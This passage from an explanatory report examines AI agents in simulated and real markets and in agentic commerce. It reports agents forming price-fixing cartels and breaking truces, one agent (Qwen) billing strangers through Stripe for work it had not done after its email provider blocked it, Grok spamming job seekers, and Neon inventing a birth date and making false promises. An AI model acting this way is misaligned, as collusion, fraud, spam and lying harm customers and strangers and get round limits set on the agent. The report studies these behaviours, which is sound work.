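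Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), in *Agent Bazaar*, studied a used-car market with a deceptive seller. Twelve sellers offered cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. Buyers could see a car's description and the seller's rating, but couldn't observe the car's quality before paying. One dishonest principal controlled up to nine of the twelve seller identities and advertised poor cars as better ones. A poor car was worth $5,000 to a buyer, so a buyer who paid $30,000 for one described as good lost $25,000.

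Ratings are the usual answer to this problem, but the dishonest principal evaded them by retiring any identity whose rating fell below 0.3 and opening a new one with a rating of 0.8. With three false identities, deception took less than 5% of sellers' revenue, and with nine it took 10% to 17%, depending on which model did the buying. Bids per round fell from about ten to six because buyers became wary of all sellers, and honest sellers lost some of that trade. The researchers designed the seller to cheat, so the experiment measures the damage deception does, not how readily the pursuit of profit leads to it.

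### Cartels

Competing sellers can all earn more if they agree to keep prices high. Researchers knew before language models that software could learn to do this. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let Q-learning programs set prices for competing firms in a simulation. They measured collusion by

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

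which is 0 under full competition and 1 if the firms together earn as much as a monopolist. The programs typically reached 0.7 to 0.9 without exchanging a single message. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own price too, and over the next several rounds both returned to the high one. This punishment makes undercutting unprofitable, so the high price survives.

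Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 set prices for competing sellers. The models arrived at prices above the competitive level, and their written plans included the aim of avoiding a price war. Both versions of the prompt called for long-run profit, but prices were higher when the prompt included a warning against anything that would undermine profit than when it included a note that a lower price sells more units.

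Agents that can email each other can collude more directly, and those in the arena have done so. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel there. In Andon Labs' later test of Fable 5, that model started every cartel across five arena games. Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations, but GPT-5.5 never did. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 joined cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, though chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games.

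Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, a Ukrainian account of reporting by TechCrunch, describes one case in which agents ran vending machines side by side on a busy street. Every agent paid $1.50 for a drink. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to management and asked for Opus to be fined or disqualified.

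Some invented sales figures show why such agreements are fragile. Suppose three machines share 90 customers a day, and everyone buys from the cheapest.

| | Daily profit per machine |
|---|---|
| All three charge $2.15 | $19.50 |
| One charges $2.14, others $2.15 | $57.60 for the one, $0 for the others |
| All three charge $2.14 | $19.20 |
| Price war at $1.60 | $3.00 |

An agent that undercuts its rivals gains $38.10 on the first day. If they merely match the new price, as Opus did, the agent then gives up only 30 cents a day, so undercutting is very profitable. If they start a price war, it gives up $16.50 a day, which wipes out the gain by the third day. A cartel therefore lasts only if its members expect a harsh response and care about future profits.

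TechRepublic lists broken truces among the warning signs. Opus 5 broke eleven over the six games, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for the third model, Kimi K3. Breaking a promise may reflect badly on an agent's character, but customers are better off when a cartel fails, because at $2.15 they pay 65 cents more than the drink costs the seller. An evaluator who wants to protect customers should object to the truce itself.

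Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed price floors and a division of products anyway. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times in its arena games and rejected it every time, and neither GPT-6 Sol nor Grok 4.7 colluded with it. Different rivals may explain part of the change, because GPT-5.6 Sol had been eager to organise collusion. But a lack of opportunity does not easily explain thirty refusals in the model's own reasoning.

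Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 were both told to make as much money as possible, so the instruction alone doesn't determine whether a model joins a cartel. What the model learned in its earlier training matters at least as much. The improvement was narrow, since Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers. Refusing cartels doesn't explain why Opus 5.5 finished with less money than Opus 5 ($9,235 against $11,182), because both figures come from solo runs, with no rivals to collude with.

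Competition reduces what an agent can earn. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 alone and $10,530 in the arena against the other two new models, and Grok 4.7's average fell from $10,537 to $7,930. Some of the difference probably went to customers through lower prices, and some was lost because three machines shared the same street, but the score counts both as worse performance.

### Price wars

Karten and colleagues also studied sellers who compete too hard for their own good. Five firms, all run by the same language model, sell an identical product for 365 days. On each day a firm's profit is

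P × units sold − c × units bought − f − τ × cash

where P is its price, c is the $1 cost of a unit, f is a daily overhead of $2, and τ is a 5% tax on the cash it holds. Each firm starts with $500 and goes bankrupt when its cash falls below zero. About 30 customers arrive each day, look at a random selection of firms and buy from the cheapest.

The results depended heavily on the model. When each customer compared three firms and no firm had special instructions, three models produced quite different markets.

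| Model | Share of firms that went bankrupt | Final price as a multiple of unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.87 | 3.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.67 | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.00 | 1.94 |

With Gemini 3 Flash, firms undercut each other until they were selling below cost. Most of them failed, and the survivor then raised its price to more than three times cost. With Sonnet 4.6, firms settled on a stable price without any help. Each bankruptcy rate comes from only three simulations with 15 firms in total, so 0.87 means that 13 went bankrupt.

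The rules are also harsh enough that a firm can go bankrupt without pricing recklessly. Under the profit formula, an idle firm would pay $27 on the first day and run out of money in about 51 days. A firm that sells its equal share of six units a day has to charge at least $1.33 to cover its overhead, so the textbook competitive price of $1 would bankrupt every firm.

More firms failed when customers compared more prices, which seems to go against the welfare theorem. When each customer saw only one firm, the failure rate fell to 0.20 or lower once three of the five firms had instructions to keep their prices above cost. The rate stayed above 0.65 with every model when customers saw all five firms, even if all five had those instructions.

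The number of firms each customer sees explains most of this. If each customer sees three firms at random out of five, 60% of customers see the cheapest firm and buy from it. The second-cheapest gets 30%, the third 10%, and the other two sell nothing, even if their prices are only a few cents higher. Every firm would get 20% if customers saw only one firm each, and the cheapest would get everyone if they saw all five. Each cent of price therefore matters more when customers see more firms, and an agent that responds to yesterday's prices will keep cutting.

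Better information for buyers is normally a point in favour of a market, and the theorem still holds if firms know their costs and stay in business at the equilibrium price. But it doesn't describe how firms reach that price, and a market with identical products, fixed overheads and agents that react one day at a time may never reach it.

Karten and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to keep the market stable. During training, survival rose from 21% to 87%, and the price settled near $2. Survival among rival firms without the training also rose, from zero to 68%, because the trained firm held its price, which let the others charge enough to survive.

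The researchers compare models by an Economic Alignment Score with four equally weighted parts: stability (few bankruptcies and steady prices), integrity (few fraudulent sales), seller profit and "welfare", which is the market's survival rate. No part of the score measures what customers pay. The trained model scored 0.79, ahead of Sonnet 4.6 at 0.60 and GPT-5.4 at 0.38.

Suppose two markets both have steady prices and no bankruptcies, but firms charge $1.40 in one and $3.50 in the other. With 30 purchases a day, customers in the second market pay $63 a day more for the same goods. The two markets score equally on stability and survival, but the second scores higher on profit and therefore overall, so a successful cartel would score very well.

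In the markets that Karten and colleagues simulated, the score happens to match customers' interests in part. Firms that survived the price wars ended up charging over $3.40, while firms in the stable markets mostly charged less. The trained firm's price of $2 is therefore better for customers than the prices that followed a crash. It is still twice the unit cost, and a competition authority might object if five rivals together adopted the stabilising firms' instruction to hold their price and not follow rivals down. The researchers included buyers' surplus in the reward for their used-car market, so they could easily add it to the overall score.

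### Real shops and real strangers

The first well-known test with real customers failed in the opposite direction, because the agent lost money and its customers benefited. In Project Vend, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run an office shop, told it to make a profit and warned it that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claude gave stock away and offered discounts to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. When someone offered it $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude only promised to keep the request in mind.

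By 2026, agents with the same kind of instruction were causing trouble for people outside the company. Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). The agents sent strangers $12,431 in invoices, almost all of it from Qwen 3.8. After its providers blocked it for sending too many emails, Qwen switched to billing people through the payment company Stripe for work it hadn't done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and spammed them.

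Nobody paid, and Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices at once. The agents earned nothing and spent about $360, plus $2,800 on running the models. These figures leave out the strangers' losses. If each of the 2,797 spam emails took ten seconds to read and delete, the agents used up almost eight hours of other people's time. The welfare theorem assumes there is no uncompensated harm of this kind, and a reward based on profit gives an agent no reason to avoid it. Sending the spam was free, so even a tiny chance of a sale made it worthwhile.

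In December 2026, Andon Labs ran a more controlled version, *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), in which three models each started five real businesses and competed on profit. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had $1,000, a bank account, a website and 77 hours. The agents could not contact strangers to sell to them, had to offer easy refunds and had to deliver within 24 hours. These rules add some of the constraints that the profit objective lacks.

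| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 to $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 to $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 to $311 |

All 15 businesses lost money, even before counting the cost of running the models. Astra came first without selling anything. It spent an average of $65 per business on advertising and turned paying customers away because it read the 24-hour delivery rule very literally. Faisal quotes Andon Labs saying that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy".

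The business run by Fable 5.2 had both the highest revenue and the largest loss. It sold two orders of same-day funeral programmes for $338 and lost $503. It is hard to tell from the accounts whether those two sales did more good than harm. The families presumably valued the programmes at more than they paid, and the ranking does not count customers' gains. Much of Fable's spending was also on advertisements, which is partly a transfer to Google.

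The agents behaved better than in the simulations, though not perfectly. Fable refused to enter a false birth date on a sign-up form, while Neon twice made one up. Neon also promised customers things it didn't yet have. Fable's refusal is some evidence that its predecessor's excuses in Vending-Bench depended partly on knowing that the customers weren't real, but Fable and its predecessor differ in many other ways, and so do the two tasks.

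### What a short scoring period rewards

Almost every new business loses money at first. Suppose one costs $300 to set up and then makes $20 a day. After 77 hours it has earned $64 and is still down $236. It breaks even on day 15 and is $7,000 ahead after a year. An agent that does nothing stays at zero, so it scores higher than an agent running this business if profit is measured after 77 hours, and far lower if it is measured after a year.

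In general, an investment of K dollars that brings in r dollars a day raises the score only if

r × T > K

where T is the number of days left to run. With T at 3.2, a $300 investment has to earn $94 a day to be worth making. Astra's caution was therefore close to the best strategy for the score, and with hindsight a loss of zero would have beaten all 15 businesses. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) adds that Astra's conclusion rested more on pessimism than on data, so it may have been right partly by luck.

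An owner who puts $1,000 into a new business usually wants to learn whether it could work, and by that standard Fable used its money better. Its business selling energy-code reports to builders made four sales for $316 and lost $134, so it must have spent about $450. Across its businesses, Fable turned 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, with the same costs, the reports would have brought in about $740 and made a profit of nearly $300. This is a rough estimate based on four sales, but an owner learns more from it than from a business that sold nothing.

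A short period also leaves out costs that come later. Suppose a customer at a vending machine asks for a $3 refund. If they get it, they keep buying one drink a week, at a margin of 65 cents. If they don't, they never come back. The seller gains from paying the refund only if at least five weeks remain. To maximise profit, an agent with a year to run should therefore pay most refunds, while one with 77 hours should pay none unless a rule requires it.

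Longer scoring periods would help with investment and refunds and give agents more reason to treat customers well, but they are slow and expensive outside a simulation. They also give agents more reason to keep a cartel together. In the invented example of the three vending machines, undercutting the cartel is profitable if the game ends within two days, because the price war comes too late to cancel the gain. With a year to go, an agent does better to keep the price at $2.15.

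## Agentic commerce in use: who pays the agent and who sees the buyer's limit

The vending machines and 77-hour businesses were experiments, but several large companies now offer agents that spend consumers' money, a practice the industry calls agentic commerce. These companies have their own ways of earning money from the agents, and shops would profit from knowing the most each buyer would pay. The buyer can end up worse off because of how the company earns its money or because a shop learns the buyer's limit, even if the agent's objective is well chosen.

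### From instruction to payment

Suppose a ChatGPT subscriber asks one of OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, to find a pair of headphones and pay with ChatGPT Wallet. The table follows the purchase as Constantin (2026) describes it in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, and adds who earns money at each step.

| Step | What happens | Who earns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The user tells the agent what to buy | OpenAI, through the subscription |
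| Search | The agent compares products | Nobody directly, though shops can buy advertising in ChatGPT |
| Approval | The user checks the items, the total and the card, then confirms with a face or fingerprint scan | Nobody |
| Payment | The card network issues a token, a stand-in card number with its own security code and expiry date, and the shop charges it | The user's bank, the card network and the shop's payment processor, which in the United States commonly share 2% to 3% of the price |
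| Delivery and returns | The shop sends the goods and deals with problems | The shop, which keeps the rest of the price |

On a $100 purchase, the bank and the payment companies get $2 or $3 between them. OpenAI currently takes no cut of the sale.

OpenAI's first attempt, Instant Checkout, worked differently. It launched in September 2025 with the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a standard OpenAI had written with the payment company Stripe. VentureBeat reported that when a user pressed "Buy", ChatGPT sent the order to the shop, which could accept or decline it and took the payment through its usual provider. The service was free for users, but shops paid a small fee on each completed purchase, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s ‘Instant Checkout’ Lets Users Shop Via ChatGPT*. OpenAI soon moved away from Instant Checkout and by March 2026 had redesigned how users find and compare products (Inquisitr,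 *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users*, 2026).

Google's equivalent is the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which it launched in January 2026 with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) describes how it works. Without a common standard, 50 assistants and 50 shops would need 2,500 separate connections. Under UCP, each shop publishes one file listing the functions its systems support, such as checkout, discounts and delivery, and the agent uses those it also supports. In Google's demonstration, an agent orders a $35 bouquet and enters a discount code, and the total falls to $31.50. The shop remains the legal seller. A separate Google standard, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), provides proof that the buyer authorised the payment, and a UCP extension links the two.

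### Shops that refuse outside agents

Amazon joined UCP's technical council in April 2026, but in September it blocked Muse, a new shopping agent from Meta. It cited security, privacy and transparency, according to Bishop (2026), *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Amazon has its own agent, Alexa for Shopping, which fills carts, tracks prices and buys things. More than 400 million people used it in a year, according to Constantin (2026), *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*.

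Other companies fall somewhere between open and closed. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) describes three policies. The shopping channel QVC lets agents complete purchases. Tapestry, a fashion company, sells through Google's AI tools but doesn't let agents use its own checkout. Walmart sells inside Google's Gemini assistant, but once a shopper picks a Walmart product, Walmart's own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket.

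Amazon's security argument has some merit. *Agentic AI* (Mousicos, 2026) points out that people give Muse their card numbers and home addresses. A shop that lets in a badly secured agent may have to deal with the resulting fraud. But the block also stops shoppers from handing the whole job, from comparing shops to paying, to an agent that doesn't favor Amazon.

Amazon has had less success in court. In March 2026 it won an order barring the AI assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon customers' accounts, but an appeals court threw the order out in August. The judges held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, so Amazon couldn't rely on the hacking laws it had invoked (Rijo, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, 2026). In September the court left that decision in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*,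 2026).

The ruling may not protect every agent, because Comet runs on the shopper's own computer while other agents run on their supplier's servers. Amazon can still forbid agents in its terms of service, and the message it shows to people who try to buy through an agent cites its conditions of use.

### Asking for advice and letting an agent pay

Far more people use AI to research purchases than let it pay for them. PYMNTS and Visa surveyed 5,241 consumers in the United States, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates in early 2026. Nearly half of the online shoppers had used AI to research their latest purchase, but trust fell as the agent got closer to payment, and people wanted to approve purchases and be able to reverse them (PYMNTS's *48% of Online Shoppers Now Use AI Before Buying* (2026)). In the United States, about 61 million people start their shopping research with AI, but shoppers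 completed 59.7% of the latest AI-assisted purchases on Amazon's own website.

Muse's traffic shows a similar pattern. In data from the security company HUMAN, which Mousicos cites, Muse accounts for 72% of daily requests from AI agents, and 84% of its requests go to product and search pages. That share doesn't measure how often Muse buys, because an agent that looks at many pages before each purchase would have a high share even if every session ended in a sale. Amazon's figure of 400 million doesn't measure purchases either, since Alexa for Shopping also answers questions and tracks prices. None of these figures counts purchases that an agent paid for.

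ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, but only American adults on the Pro subscription can use Wallet to let it pay. Visa expects people to approve most agent purchases themselves at first, according to Fortune (2026).

### What a payment mandate can express

A person who checks every purchase can catch the agent's mistakes at the checkout. But OpenAI plans to let users approve purchases in advance within "spending limits, purchase categories, or time periods" (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*).

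A payment mandate is a signed record of what an agent may buy. In the first version of AP2, which Google published in September 2025, a shopper who was present signed a cart mandate, which listed the exact items and the total. A shopper who would be away signed an intent mandate, which set the conditions for a later purchase. The intent mandate contained a description in ordinary language and an expiry time, and it could also name permitted shops or products and require that the purchase be refundable.

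For example, a runner might authorise an agent to buy one pair of refundable trail shoes in size 42 by noon on Friday, for at most $120 including delivery. Software can check all of these conditions and reject a price of $121 or an order placed at 12:05 that day. If the agent buys two pairs, the runner has good evidence for a dispute.

The mandate doesn't record how much more the runner would pay for a better pair. Suppose one pair costs $119 and is worth $125 to the runner, while another costs $90 and is worth $160. Both meet every condition, but the runner's surplus is $6 on the first and $70 on the second. A price cap is a constraint, so it rules out some bad purchases but doesn't rank the rest. The agent still needs an objective, and if it's a bad one, the mandate limits the runner's loss but doesn't prevent it.

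A mandate also can't cover circumstances the runner didn't foresee, such as a sprained ankle on Wednesday. Shahidi and colleagues argue that agents have to learn when to act alone and when to defer to their principals. A mandate can include a crude version of this, such as a rule to ask before spending more than $80, but the injury matters just as much for a $70 purchase. A short expiry time helps more, because it leaves less time for circumstances to change.

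### How the supplier earns its money

A supplier can have a financial interest in particular choices even when the agent has the right objective and a sound mandate. For example, a buyer might complain that a kettle has become slow and ask an agent what to do.

| Advice | Price | Worth to the buyer | Buyer's surplus | 10% commission | Most the maker could pay for an advertisement, per sale | Flat fee per purchase |
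|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descale the old kettle | $0 | $35 | $35 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Buy a basic kettle | $30 | $60 | $30 | $3 | $8 | $2 |
| Buy a fashionable kettle | $50 | $65 | $15 | $5 | $30 | $2 |
| Buy a luxury kettle | $90 | $95 | $5 | $9 | $20 | $2 |

The buyer does best by descaling the old kettle. A supplier that earns a commission makes the most from the luxury kettle, as it did from the most expensive printer in the earlier example. A supplier that sells advertising makes the most from the fashionable kettle, because its maker has the largest profit margin and can pay the most for each sale. A supplier that charges a flat fee per purchase earns $2 whichever new kettle the buyer chooses, but nothing if the buyer keeps the old one. A supplier funded by subscriptions earns the same in all four cases.

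Commissions can weaken an agent's effort as well as bias its choices. Human agents often charge a percentage of the transaction, and Shahidi and colleagues attribute the large sums involved partly to the extraordinary effort that strong incentives produce. But the incentive to gain the last few thousand dollars can be weak. In 2008 Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson found that American estate agents sold their own homes for about 3.7% more than comparable homes they sold for clients, and left them on the market about 9.5 days longer. An agent who personally keeps 1.5% of the price gets only $150 for raising it by $10,000, so the agent rarely has much reason to wait for a better offer. A seller's agent still gains from a higher price, as the client does, but a buyer's agent on commission gains when the client pays more.

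The case for advertising is stronger than the kettle example suggests. The economist Phillip Nelson argued in the 1970s that makers of good products can afford to advertise more because satisfied customers come back. His argument is plausible for coffee, which people buy every month, but less so for kettles. It also depends on customers noticing how good the product is. If an agent reorders automatically, a poor product can keep its sales until somebody complains.

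Subscriptions work best in the example, but they give the supplier little reason to search hard. If another round of searching costs the supplier 50 cents in computing and saves the user $3 on average, the user would want the agent to continue. The supplier, however, gains only if the user notices the saving and renews because of it. A subscription therefore rewards savings that users notice, and perhaps agreeable answers, more than savings they never see.

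Most suppliers combine several kinds of income. OpenAI sells subscriptions and advertising. Amazon earns from the sale and from the advertisements around it. In November 2026, Amazon began letting invited customers order from Alexa for Shopping by text message. It didn't say whether the replies would include advertisements, according to *Amazon's Alexa for Shopping takes orders by text, invite-only for now* (Rijo, 2026). A text conversation has room for only a few products, so paid placement could matter more there than on a page of search results.

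### Signs of steering

Instant Checkout is a useful case because its fee and part of its ranking policy are public. The fee was said not to influence ChatGPT's product results. But eWeek's *You Can Now Pay for Stuff in ChatGPT* reported that when several shops sold the same product, ChatGPT could rank one with Instant Checkout higher, on the grounds that this improved the user's experience. Price and availability also affected the ranking.

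Both statements can be true. The fee might not have affected the choice of product, while the choice of shop favoured those that paid it, because only shops with Instant Checkout paid. The buyer's possible loss was limited, since the product was the same and only the price, delivery and service could differ. But these descriptions of policy don't show how often the rule changed what someone bought, or whether the easier checkout was worth any difference in price.

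Researchers could measure steering by randomly varying which shop pays the agent's supplier, much as the ACES experiments varied labels to measure their effect. Any difference between how often the agent chose a shop when that shop paid and when it didn't would be steering, whatever the reason for it. An outsider can't easily do this with a commercial agent, because only the supplier can change who pays.

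Regulators have measured steering by search engines, an older kind of intermediary. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. The Commission found that Google placed its own service at or near the top, while even the highest-ranked rival appeared on average only on page four, which few people reach. A shopping agent might read that far, but its user sees only what the agent reports.

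### When the limit becomes the price

Steering affects which product a buyer gets. If the shop learns the buyer's limit, it can also change the price. Suppose a pair of headphones costs a shop $60 to supply and a buyer would pay at most $150. The shop normally charges everyone $100, but if it knew this buyer's limit, it could charge them up to $150.

| | Posted price of $100 | Price of $150 |
|---|---|---|
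| Buyer's surplus | $50 | $0 |
| Shop's profit | $40 | $90 |
| Total surplus | $90 | $90 |

At $150 the buyer gains nothing from the purchase. Total surplus hasn't changed, so anyone who judges the market by it would see no harm. The purchase would also pass a check against the mandate, since the price is within the limit.

The limit can reach the shop in several ways. In Google's early sample code for AP2, the shopping agent passed the intent mandate to the shop's agent, which used it to look for suitable products. If the mandate's description included the words "up to $150", the shop's agent received them too. Alavi and Nozari found that an agent can also reveal the limit through the way it shops. And when the shop supplies the agent, as Amazon does, the seller receives the buyer's instructions from the start. That doesn't show that Amazon uses them to set prices, but the buyer couldn't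 easily tell if it did.

To protect the buyer, the card network could check the limit in private and tell the shop only whether it approves the charge. This works only if the shop can't keep trying new prices. A shop that started at $200 and came down by $5 after every refusal would end within $5 of the limit.

A rough estimate of the limit is less useful to the shop than the exact figure. If the shop knows only that the limit lies between $130 and $170, with every value equally likely, it earns the most by charging $130. A price of $150 would add $20 to the profit on each sale but lose half the sales. At $130, the buyer keeps $20 of surplus on average, still much less than the $50 at the posted price.

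Competition protects buyers better than secrecy. If another shop sells the same headphones for $100 and the agent can buy there, the first shop can't charge $150 even if it knows the buyer's limit. Buyers therefore benefit from an agent that can compare shops and leave, while shops have a reason to keep such an agent out. The merchants surveyed by PYMNTS and Visa wanted to keep control of pricing and stop agents from steering shoppers to competitors.

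### Lower prices for poorer buyers

Personalised prices can also help people whom a single price excludes. Suppose three people would pay at most $150, $120 and $70 for the headphones, and the third is a student with little money. The shop's most profitable single price is $120, which brings two sales and a profit of $120. At $150 it would make $90, and at $70 it would make $30.

| | Everyone pays $120 | Everyone pays their own limit | $120, but $65 for students |
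|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers served | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Buyers' total surplus | $30 | $0 | $35 |
| Shop's profit | $120 | $160 | $125 |
| Total surplus | $150 | $160 | $160 |

Both kinds of personalised pricing get headphones to the student and raise the total by $10, but the student gains only from the student discount. A shop that knows everyone's limit charges the student exactly $70, which is all the headphones are worth to the student, so it serves poorer buyers without making them better off. The argument for personalised pricing is therefore strongest when the shop's information is crude, and it gets weaker as agents reveal more.

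Personalised prices are usually crude in practice, and some evidence suggests that many buyers gain from them. In a 2023 study, the economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra used a pricing experiment at the recruitment website ZipRecruiter to estimate the effect of setting a separate price for each customer. They found that customers as a group would lose, but more than 60% would benefit. These customers were businesses, so the result doesn't show that poorer people would gain.

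A shop that prices by willingness to pay would sometimes charge poorer buyers more than richer ones. Someone on a low income whose refrigerator breaks in July may accept almost any price for same-day delivery, while a richer neighbour with a second refrigerator can wait for a sale.

### Rules on prices and rankings

American law generally allows shops to charge consumers different prices, except on grounds such as race. Recent rules mostly require disclosure. Under a New York law that took effect in November 2025, businesses must display a notice when they use an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price. Since 2022, the European Union has required traders to tell consumers when automated decision-making has personalised a price. The same reforms require online marketplaces to explain what determines their rankings, and sites with product searches to disclose when a seller has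 paid for a higher place.

In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, reported early findings that companies selling pricing tools could use details such as a person's location, browsing history and mouse movements. A spending limit stated by the person's own agent would be far more informative than any of these. The limit would probably count as personal data under the New York law if the shop can link it to a particular customer, but it is less clear whether a budget attached to an anonymous request would count.

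Disclosure could be more useful to agents than to people. A person who sees the notice learns that the price is personalized but not what others pay, and few people would start again in a private browser window to find out. An agent could do that in seconds, then buy at whichever price is lower.

None of these rules requires an AI agent's supplier to put the buyer first. A human agent generally owes the client loyalty and may not take a secret commission from the other side. The judges in the Perplexity case treated the AI assistant as a tool, not a person, and a tool can't owe anyone loyalty. Any such duty would have to fall on the supplier, through its contract with the user or through legislation. The judges were interpreting hacking laws, so their ruling doesn't settle what Perplexity owes its users.

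## Reward designs that do not rely on money alone

If neither the law nor the supplier's income guarantees an agent's loyalty, its loyalty depends largely on the goals developers give it. Developers can restrict how it makes money, give it a fuller description of what the principal wants, judge it by what happens after the purchase, or have it treat its stated objective as evidence of the real one. Each of these approaches requires information that prices don't contain.

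### Limits on what the agent may do for money

A constrained objective still maximises a sum of money but rules out some ways of getting it:

maximise (value − price), subject to quality ≥ floor, price ≤ cap and no false statements

The agent discards every option that breaks a limit and picks the best of the rest. For the three printers, if the limit were a minimum print quality that only A fails, even the agent rewarded for unspent budget would correctly buy B, because B leaves $60 and C leaves $5. If B failed too, that agent would buy C.

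Strict floors also reject good purchases. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026), a shopping agent is told to buy a product only if every listed feature suits the user, and otherwise to buy nothing. If three products are on sale, each with three listed features, and each feature has a 70% chance of suiting the user, the agent buys nothing 28% of the time. With six features per listing, it buys nothing 69% of the time, although the products may be no worse.

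Unlike a penalty in training, a rule in the prompt works only as well as the model follows instructions. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, found that ten models followed explicitly stated rules almost perfectly. But training with money as the reward can weaken this habit. The models in *Moloch's Bargain* became more deceptive even though their prompt told them to stay truthful.

A penalty changes what the model learns:

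reward = profit − F × (number of violations detected)

If a checker catches a share q of lies and the reward deducts F dollars for each one caught, a lie that earns g dollars raises the average reward whenever g is greater than qF. The false soda quote in Vending-Bench 2 could have been worth about $1,250 over a year. With a checker that catches one lie in five, the penalty would have to exceed $6,250 to make that lie unprofitable. The model also receives no penalty for lies the checker misses, so training may teach it to lie where detection is hard.

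Spending caps avoid this problem because ordinary software can enforce them outside the model, as payment mandates do. Honesty is harder to enforce this way, so it depends more on training.

Some evidence suggests that training changes economic behaviour more than prompts do. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, by Chen, Hansen and Lu, tested GPT-4o in games about trust, cooperation and fair division. Telling the model to be selfish or to follow Kantian ethics changed its average behaviour only modestly, while training it on a few hundred examples changed its estimated preferences much more. One trained version learned to maximise its own payoff, and another also learned to give weight to acting as it would want everyone to act. When both set prices under a prompt that warned against undermining profits, the selfish version settled at the monopoly price, while the other resisted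 stable collusion. The training used examples of good choices and no penalties, so it provides only indirect evidence about penalties. Karten and colleagues trained a firm to stabilise its market, and their results also suggest that training can change economic behaviour.

### Trade-offs between features

Conjoint analysis is a market research method for inferring how much people value each feature of a product from their choices between whole products. In a simple version, an agent asks about one feature at a time. It might start by assuming that a quiet printer, cheap ink and a scanner are each worth between $0 and $80 to its principal. For each feature, it asks whether the principal would pay $40 extra, then asks again at $60 if the answer is yes or $20 if it is no.

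| Feature | $40 extra? | Second question | Value lies between | Value used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | No | $20: yes | $20 and $40 | $30 |
| Cheap ink | Yes | $60: no | $40 and $60 | $50 |
| Scanner | No | $20: no | $0 and $20 | $10 |

If a basic printer is worth $100 to the principal, the surplus from any printer is

100 + 30 (if quiet) + 50 (if ink is cheap) + 10 (if it scans) − price

A basic printer at $90 gives a surplus of $10, a noisy one with cheap ink and a scanner at $130 gives $30, and a quiet one with cheap ink and no scanner at $145 gives $35. An agent that minimises price would buy the basic printer, so asking six questions has gained the principal $25. It is still unclear which of the other two is better, because the ranges in the table mean the quiet printer could be anything from $15 worse to $25 better than the one with the scanner.

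Each further question halves the range for one feature. Narrowing the ranges for ten features from $80 to $5 each would take 40 questions, which few people would answer to buy a printer. Surveys save time by varying several features at once and fitting a statistical model to the answers. *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion* (2025) used a survey of 14 questions, each a choice among three products. At 20 seconds a question, that takes almost five minutes, which is reasonable when buying a refrigerator but too long when buying a stapler. The formula also assumes that a feature is worth the same whatever other features the product has, but a document feeder is worthless on a printer that can't scan.

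People often have no opinion to report. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature before they could answer. Examples produced a preference in 85% of cases and explanations in 75%.

Saracay and colleagues also built a benchmark in which simulated shoppers learn what they want only if the agent shows or explains the right things. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the shopper's full preferences at the start. When it had to help the shopper form those preferences over five turns, the shopper ended up with the right item 27.6% of the time. None of the five models tested exceeded 56%. Real shoppers may be more or less teachable than simulated ones, but the gap is so large that better search alone is unlikely to close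 it.

An agent that teaches people what to want can steer them toward whatever earns its supplier money. For example, an agent that earns commission on printers could explain at length why a second paper tray matters before asking a user about paper handling. The user would answer sincerely, but the resulting utility function would favour expensive printers.

### Returns, use and later satisfaction

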